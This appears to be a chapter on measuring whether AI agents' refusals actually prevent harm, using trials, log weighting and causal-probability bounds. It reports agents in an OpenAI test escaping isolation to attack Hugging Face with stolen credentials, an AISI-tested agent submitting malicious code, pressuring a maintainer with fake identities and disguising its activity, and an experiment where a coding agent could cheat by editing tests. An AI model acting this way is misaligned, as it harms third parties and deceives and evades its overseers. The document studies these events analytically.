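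A test could randomly block some of the changes that A would make, or release some of those that A stops. In the server example, A allows 865 changes and 3 of them cause outages, so blocking one at random would prevent an outage about 0.3% of the time. Releasing a change that A stopped would cause an outage 20% of the time. This gap shows that the changes A stops are much more likely to cause outages than the ones it allows.

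In a longer job, A may stop again after the company releases its first stop, so the company has to decide how to treat later stops. It can continue releasing stops at random, keep all later stops, or release every stop throughout the job. These options correspond to the three effects above. Releasing every stop compares A with a version of itself that can't stop. Keeping all later stops shows the effect of a single stop when A otherwise works normally. If the company randomly releases only one stop in five, most runs with one release will have no other, so the estimate of a single stop's effect depends less on a statistical model than it would if the company released half the stops.

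Stops are harder to randomise than tool calls because an agent may refuse in ordinary text. The software must recognise the refusal, probably with the help of another language model, before it can randomly decide whether to override it. To override it, the software also needs an action to carry out. The request may already spell out a server change, but if an agent refuses to "clean up the old data", there is no command to run.

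In another experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, a coding agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash worked on ImpossibleBench, where it could cheat by editing the tests or stop and report that the tests contradicted each other. After each failed attempt, it was randomly given either a neutral note or one that encouraged cheating. The encouragement raised the share of runs with a violation by 9.4 percentage points when one attempt remained (interval 2.9 to 15.9) and by 3.3 points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1). Encouragement may have a larger effect near the end of a task, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

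### Judges with and without a risk score

Sometimes nobody is willing to override a stop at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomised the advice instead of the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release an arrested person without payment or to require cash bail. The judge made the decision in all 1,891 cases, but in about half of them, chosen at random, the judge also saw a computer-generated risk score and recommendation.

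If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can see the mistake of requiring bail from someone who would have committed no crime after release, just as nobody can see which of A's stops were unnecessary. In a talk with the same title, Imai (2025) gave the following counts.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
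| Released, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

We can calculate the difference in unnecessary bail between the two groups, even though we can't tell whether bail was unnecessary in any single case. Because the assignment was random, the share of people who would commit no crime if released should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge either released these people, which was correct, or required bail, which was unnecessary. The group with the score had 0.7 points more correct releases, so it must have had 0.7 points fewer unnecessary bail decisions.

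Releases followed by a crime were also 1.1 points less common in that group, so wrong decisions were about 1.7 points less common in total. With this many cases, chance could move the raw difference by about 7 points either way, so there is no good evidence that the score helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the cases and also found no significant difference. They analyzed interim data and describe the results as an illustration of the method.

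The calculation assumes that the score affects what happens only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told people their scores and they behaved differently as a result.

The company could use this design by letting its engineers make every final decision and showing them A's verdict on a random half of the changes. It would learn whether A's advice improves the engineers' decisions, and nobody would be forced to make a change that looks dangerous.

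### Evaluating an algorithm that never decided

Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the algorithm acting alone, although it never decided a case. They knew its recommendation in every case, so they only had to consider the cases where it disagreed with the judge. Among the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the algorithm recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and the records include what those people did after release. For another 89 people, the algorithm recommended release but the judge required bail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released.

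Because 89 outcomes are unknown, the comparison gives a range instead of a single number. The other half of the experiment narrows the range, because judges who saw the score required bail against its advice in only 70 of 948 cases, which leaves fewer outcomes unknown. Based on these counts, the range for the difference in wrong decisions is at most about 15 points wide, before allowing for chance.

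That was narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would require unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. It was unclear whether the algorithm would release more people who went on to commit crimes. The judges' decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Llama 3, an older language model given the same information as the algorithm, also required unnecessary bail more often than the judges.

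The company can use this method on any agent that it can run on recorded changes. It won't know the outcomes of changes that the agent would have made but the engineers stopped, so the range will be narrow only if there are few such changes.

### Weighting the logs

Often the only data are logs from a period when nobody assigned cases at random. The company can still correct for the uneven assignment if it knows how likely each case was to go to the agent that handled it. It divides each outcome by that probability, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

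Suppose the company has logs of 10,000 changes. A triage program rated 2,000 of them risky, and 900 of those were hazardous. It rated the other 8,000 safe, and 100 of those were hazardous. It sent 80% of the changes it rated risky and 20% of those it rated safe to A, and the rest to B.

| Changes | Agent | Probability of going to this agent | Hazardous changes that went ahead | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
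| Look risky | A | 0.8 | 72 | 90 |
| Look safe | A | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Look risky | B | 0.2 | 36 | 180 |
| Look safe | B | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |

In the raw logs, A let through 74 hazards in 3,200 changes (23 per 1,000) and B let through 52 in 6,800 (8 per 1,000), so A looks about three times as bad. The weighted counts estimate how many hazards each agent would have let through if it had handled all 10,000 changes. The estimates are 100 for A and 200 for B, which match their true rates.

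A *doubly robust* estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts each case's outcome, much as Meng and colleagues combined predictions with replays. If the company has to estimate the triage probabilities, the result will still be about right in a large log as long as either the probabilities or the predictions are correct.

### Choices that almost never happened

Weighting works only if every choice had some chance of happening. If the triage program had sent all the risky-looking changes to A, the logs would contain nothing about how B handles them. If it had sent 1% of them to B, each hazard that B let through would count as 100, so one hazard more or less in the logs would change B's estimated total by half the true total.

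Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of its data. Even so, it claims to evaluate only single turns of a conversation, not the long-term result of using a different coach. Weights multiply over a series of decisions, so estimates quickly become unstable in long episodes.

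This is a serious problem for measuring the effect of stops, because A stops almost every time at the most obvious hazards. The logs then contain no similar changes that went ahead, so the company can get them only from a release or a replay. In less obvious cases, A's own randomness can help, because its choice depends only on what it has read and on random variation. If the logs contain everything A read, the company can rerun the decision many times to estimate how often A stops there. If A went ahead at a point where it stops 90% of the time, the company counts that outcome ten times. This method doesn't work for human judges, because they notice things that no log contains.

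The weights should be based on the choice to stop or go ahead, not on the exact text the agent wrote. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that any particular long reply has a tiny probability and that ratios between these probabilities are unstable. If each of 1,000 words is 1% more likely under one model than under another, the whole reply is about 21,000 times more likely. *OTROPE* proposes a method that doesn't use these probabilities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on the logs to simulate what the new agent would do and how its environment would respond, so the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

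*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the probabilities a company chooses in advance strongly affect the accuracy of the estimate, and that giving every action the same chance can work badly if the policy of interest uses only a few actions. If the company mainly doubts A's stops on configuration changes, it should release more of those changes and fewer of the other actions A stops.

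### Model upgrades as natural experiments

Companies often upgrade their agents in stages, which creates an unplanned comparison. Suppose one team switches from B to A in March, while another keeps B until June. The table shows outages per 1,000 changes.

| | December to February | March to May |
|---|---|---|
| Team that switched in March | 6 | 4 |
| Team still using B | 8 | 9 |

Outages fell by 2 in the team that switched and rose by 1 in the other, so the estimated effect of the upgrade is −3 per 1,000. This method, *difference-in-differences*, can be used even if one team's work is riskier than the other's. But it assumes that without the upgrade, both teams' outage rates would have changed by the same amount. It also needs a lot of data. Even with 10,000 changes behind each figure in the table, chance could move the estimate by about 3 in either direction.

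The assumption can easily fail. If the company upgraded the first team because that team had just had unusually many outages, its outage rate would probably have fallen anyway. A new model may also come with new prompts and tools, and the estimate then covers the combined effect of all three. When the second team switches in June, the first team is a fair comparison only if its results have settled, and they may still be changing as its engineers get used to A. If a provider upgrades every customer on the same day, no team is left on the old model from which to estimate the effect of other changes.

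People may also change what they ask for. Frauen and colleagues note that models, users and tasks adapt to one another over time, which makes past logs a poorer guide to future use. Engineers who find that A is reliable may start giving it riskier changes. The number of outages could then stay the same after the upgrade, even though A handles any given change better than B did.

### Difficulty that nobody recorded

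Weighting has a similar weakness. Returning to the 10,000 logged changes, suppose engineers sometimes know that a change is dangerous for reasons the triage program can't see, and ask for A to handle it. Of the risky-looking changes, 80% still go to A overall, but A now gets 90% of the hazardous ones. It therefore lets through 81 of those hazards instead of 72, and B lets through 18 instead of 36. The weighted totals become

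A: 81 ÷ 0.8 + 10 = 111
B: 18 ÷ 0.2 + 20 = 110.

The agents now look equally good, although A still lets through half as many of the hazards it receives. Neither more logs nor a doubly robust estimate would help, because the estimate's predictions rely on the same recorded features. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and recorded context are enough to correct for how routers assign queries to models.

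The company can use a negative control, such as the number of outages on each server in the month before the change, to look for signs of the problem. If, after weighting, A's changes still come from servers with more of these outages, the triage features are incomplete. Finding no such difference is only mildly reassuring, because the engineers may have known about a danger unrelated to past outages.

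A *sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, sending 90% of the risky-looking hazards to A instead of 80% was enough to hide A's entire advantage, so these logs alone don't show that the agents are equally good. The most reliable solution is to assign some of the changes at random, without letting engineers override the assignment, and check whether the results agree with the weighted estimate from the rest of the logs.

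## Judging a claim about one incident

Suppose agent A refuses a hazardous server change, nothing breaks, and the company reports that the refusal prevented an outage. Trials and logs give averages over many changes, but this claim is about a single one, and nobody saw what would have happened if that change had gone ahead. Usually the company can only estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

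### The probability of necessity

The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both did happen. Judea Pearl defined it in 1999. Here the cause is A's stop and the outcome is that the servers stayed up, so

PN = P(outage if the change goes ahead | A stopped it and no outage followed).

Even a perfect randomized trial can't generally give an exact value for PN, because PN depends on both potential outcomes of the same change. However, a trial can limit the possible values. Let s be the share of hazardous changes that cause no outage when stopped, and g the share that cause no outage when they go ahead. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that

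max(0, s − g) ÷ s ≤ PN ≤ min(s, 1 − g) ÷ s,

and that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions.

In the server example, stopping a change never causes an outage, so s is 1. The later check catches 70% of the hazardous changes that go ahead, so g is 0.70. Both ends of the range are then 0.30, so there is a 30% chance that A's refusal prevented an outage.

Now suppose an outage follows 5% of stops, perhaps because some of the stopped changes were also urgent repairs. Then s is 0.95, and PN lies between 0.25 ÷ 0.95 = 26% and 0.30 ÷ 0.95 = 32%. Out of 100 hazardous changes, 30 would be followed by an outage if they went ahead and 5 if they were stopped. PN is a range because the trial doesn't show whether any changes would be followed by an outage either way. If all 5 are among the 30, stopping prevents an outage in 25 of the 95 cases where no outage follows a stop. If none are,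 stopping prevents an outage in 30 of the 95. The company can settle on 26% only if it knows that stopping never causes an outage that going ahead would have avoided.

The range can be much wider. If outages follow half of the changes that go ahead and half of those that are stopped, PN could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Blame for an outage is easier to support than credit for avoiding one. Suppose A had let the change through and an outage had followed. Going ahead raises the risk from 5% to 30%, or sixfold, so by the same reasoning the chance that stopping would have avoided this outage (PN) is at least 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Credit is harder to support because most hazardous changes turn out fine anyway, whereas few of the outages that follow them would have happened without the change. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk.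 They show that this rule is cautious, because PN must then be above 50% if the comparison is free of confounding.

### From an average change to this one

The 30% describes a typical hazardous change. A chooses which changes to stop, and may be better or worse than chance at picking the ones that the later check would miss. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine a trial with ordinary logs. Suppose a trial shows that 30 of every 100 hazardous changes cause an outage if they go ahead, while the logs show that A let 10 of 100 through and none of them did. All 30 must then be among the 90 that A stopped, which raises PN to 33%. (This ignores chance differences between the trial and the logs.)

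Details of the particular change can matter more. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) narrows the range by calculating it separately for cases with similar recorded features. Suppose 20 of the 100 hazardous changes affect network settings, which the later check never examines, and the check misses 10 of the other 80. The average is still 30%, but PN is 100% for a network change and 12.5% for any other. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by using whatever the investigators know about how the system works, even if they can't draw a complete diagram of causes.

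If the company isn't sure that A stopped the change, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the supposed cause happened. For example, if the log is incomplete and there is an 80% chance that A stopped the change, the 30% probability of causation falls to 24%.

The comparator can lower the figure much further. In the paired test, A stopped 90 hazardous changes, and the weaker agent B would have gone ahead with 14 of those. If the company doesn't know what B would have done with this particular change, the chance that using A instead of B prevented an outage is

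14/90 × 0.30 = 0.047,

or about 5%. The company can improve on the 5% by giving B this change several times from a saved state, as long as the restored state behaves like the original. If B always stops, the chance falls to about zero, and if B always goes ahead, it rises to 30%.

### When another barrier would have been enough

Suppose a change needs approval from both A and an engineer, and both refuse. This is *overdetermination*, which means that several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. PN is zero for each refusal because the other would still have blocked the change, even though the change would have gone through if both had approved it.

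It seems odd to conclude that neither refusal contributed to the result. Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016) offers a more flexible test. Something was a cause if changing it, while holding some of the other facts as they actually were, would have changed the outcome. When either of two causes would have been enough alone, you have to change both, so Halpern treats the two refusals together as the cause and each one as part of it.

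Halpern's test gives a more surprising answer when a barrier comes later, because the answer depends on which facts the description includes. Suppose A stops a change that the later check would certainly have caught. The check caught nothing, because nothing reached it. If you hold that fact fixed and imagine that A went ahead, an outage follows, so A's stop counts as a cause of the servers staying up. But if the description includes only the fact that the check was working, and you hold that fixed, there is no outage and A's stop is not a cause.

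People's intuitions are similarly divided. In an example by the philosopher Michael McDermott, a fielder catches a cricket ball heading for a window, but a brick wall stands between the fielder and the window. Few people would say that the catch saved the window. If a second fielder stood there instead of the wall, many people would credit the first fielder. A permission system that always blocks deletions is like the wall, and a tired reviewer who might have noticed the problem is more like the second fielder.

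Hana Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A person's degree is 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. The agent and the engineer who both refused therefore have a degree of 1/2 each. In a vote won 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. These numbers can help divide credit or blame, but they don't measure how many outages the company would have without A.

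### Two definitions of harm

Claims that an agent "prevented harm" also depend on what counts as harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens et al., 2022) defines an action as harming someone to the extent that it leaves them worse off than a default action would have. In its example, half of patients survive a disease without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive, so 80% survive overall. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have the same survival rate, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without treatment, who make up 10% of all patients. This is a strong argument for the counterfactual definition, because most doctors and patients would care about that difference, and survival rates alone don't show it.

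The counterfactual definition can miss harm when another cause would soon have produced the same outcome. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's database one minute before a faulty script would have deleted it. The agent leaves the customer hardly worse off than they would have been, so under a simple counterfactual definition it did almost no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, instead defines harm as causing an outcome worse than some default level. The script deleted nothing, because the database was already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the agent left the database alone, the database survives. The agent therefore caused the loss and, under this definition, harmed the customer.

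The counterfactual definition seems more useful when a company is deciding whether to keep using an agent, because the company wants to know what would change without it. The causal definition often fits better when the question is who should apologize or pay. Both definitions need a default, and the choice of default can be controversial. For example, if an agent fails to warn a customer about somebody else's mistake, whether the agent did harm depends on whether the customer was entitled to a warning.

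The further claim that the agent refused *because* it expected harm needs separate evidence. Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from behavior alone how harmful an agent believes its own actions are, even if the agent acts on a consistent model of the world.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

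METR describes one agent that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. METR's main findings don't explain why the rest of the 500 agents took no part, so we can't assume they refused. Among the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts and warns that they made mistakes, so it may have missed other refusals.

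The one known refusal didn't prevent the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that any 50 of the 700 agents could have carried it out. Then 651 would have had to refuse for it to fail, and each participant's degree of responsibility would be 1/651. But the agents were not interchangeable, because a few made discoveries that allowed hundreds of others to join. A refusal by one of those few might have delayed or prevented the attack if no other agent had soon made the same discovery, but METR did not test this.

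We have better evidence that a different stop changed something. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent objected on ethical grounds, and the first seems to have dropped the idea. The objection probably prevented the email, although the first agent was already hesitant and might have decided against it anyway. We don't know whether the owner would have granted access, so it's much less clear that the objection prevented any harm.

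METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. An alert could have mattered more than a refusal, because a person at OpenAI could have shut down all the agents at once. It would have helped only if someone had read it and acted quickly enough.

Even the end of the attack is hard to attribute. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after activity had fallen sharply. To say how much harm the lockout prevented, we would need to know what those agents would have done next.

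### The maintainer who rejected the code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own between July 25 and 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security test in which agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

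The refusal kept the code out of the project, at least at that moment. Whether it prevented harm depends on whether anyone would have run the code before someone else noticed the problem. A member of the public also suspected that the code was malicious and examined it in a secure environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual internet traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. Either response might have limited the damage if the maintainer had approved the code.

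On the other hand, the refusal alone might not have been enough. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. If the agent would eventually have succeeded without AISI's shutdown, then the maintainer's refusal and the shutdown were both necessary to prevent the harm, which is the opposite of overdetermination.

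AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It says that human judgment and good security practice stopped the worst outcomes, in several cases narrowly. That is a reasonable reading, but AISI doesn't estimate how many maintainers would have approved the code. Researchers could study that by showing a harmless version of the code and messages to other maintainers who had agreed to take part. The share who rejected it would help show whether almost any maintainer would have done the same or the project was lucky to have this one.

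### Replaying a crash with a reference driver

Road-safety researchers already make this kind of comparison. They reconstruct a crash from evidence such as police records and vehicle damage, then simulate it with a different driver in one of the vehicles. A *reference driver* is a model of how a person with a specified level of skill and attention would respond.

In an early study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), John Scanlon and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. They replaced the driver who started the conflict with Waymo's system in 52 simulations, and it avoided every crash. When they replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39. But they had no reference driver to compare the system with, only people who had crashed, some of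 whom were speeding or drunk, so we can't tell how many of these crashes an ordinary careful driver would also have avoided.

In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues added an imaginary reference driver who was sober and always watching the danger. Of 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, this driver avoided 10 and Waymo's system avoided 12. That is 12 more than the original drivers avoided, but only 2 more than the reference driver. Few real drivers are always this attentive, so the system's advantage over typical drivers is probably somewhere in between.

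Waymo has since applied the method to new crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Unlike most claims about AI agents, this one includes a clear comparison.

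The comparison still depends on when the simulated person takes over. If that happens when the child appears, with the car already going 17 mph, the comparison covers only the braking. A careful driver might have been going more slowly past a school. The same problem arises when B takes over a job that A began. Waymo also has an interest in the result, so outside researchers should be able to run the model with other assumptions.

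The server company could choose a reference agent, such as B with a standard checklist, before any incident occurs, because afterward it could easily pick one that makes A look good. If A is later said to have prevented an outage, the company would restore the saved state and run the reference agent 20 times. If the reference agent went ahead in 8 runs, the chance that A prevented an outage that the reference agent would have allowed is about 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%.

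### Questions to ask about a claimed save

1. Who or what would have made the decision instead of this agent?
2. Did the agent choose to stop, or did it fail, time out or run into a barrier?
3. What else had to go wrong before anyone was harmed, and how often does that happen?
4. Who else could have caught the problem, and would they have acted in time?
5. Did the same harm happen later by another route?
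6. Does the probability come from a trial, a replay or somebody's reading of the transcript?
7. How many similar stops made no difference, and did anyone report those?
8. Is the claim meant to show what would change without the agent, or who deserves the credit?
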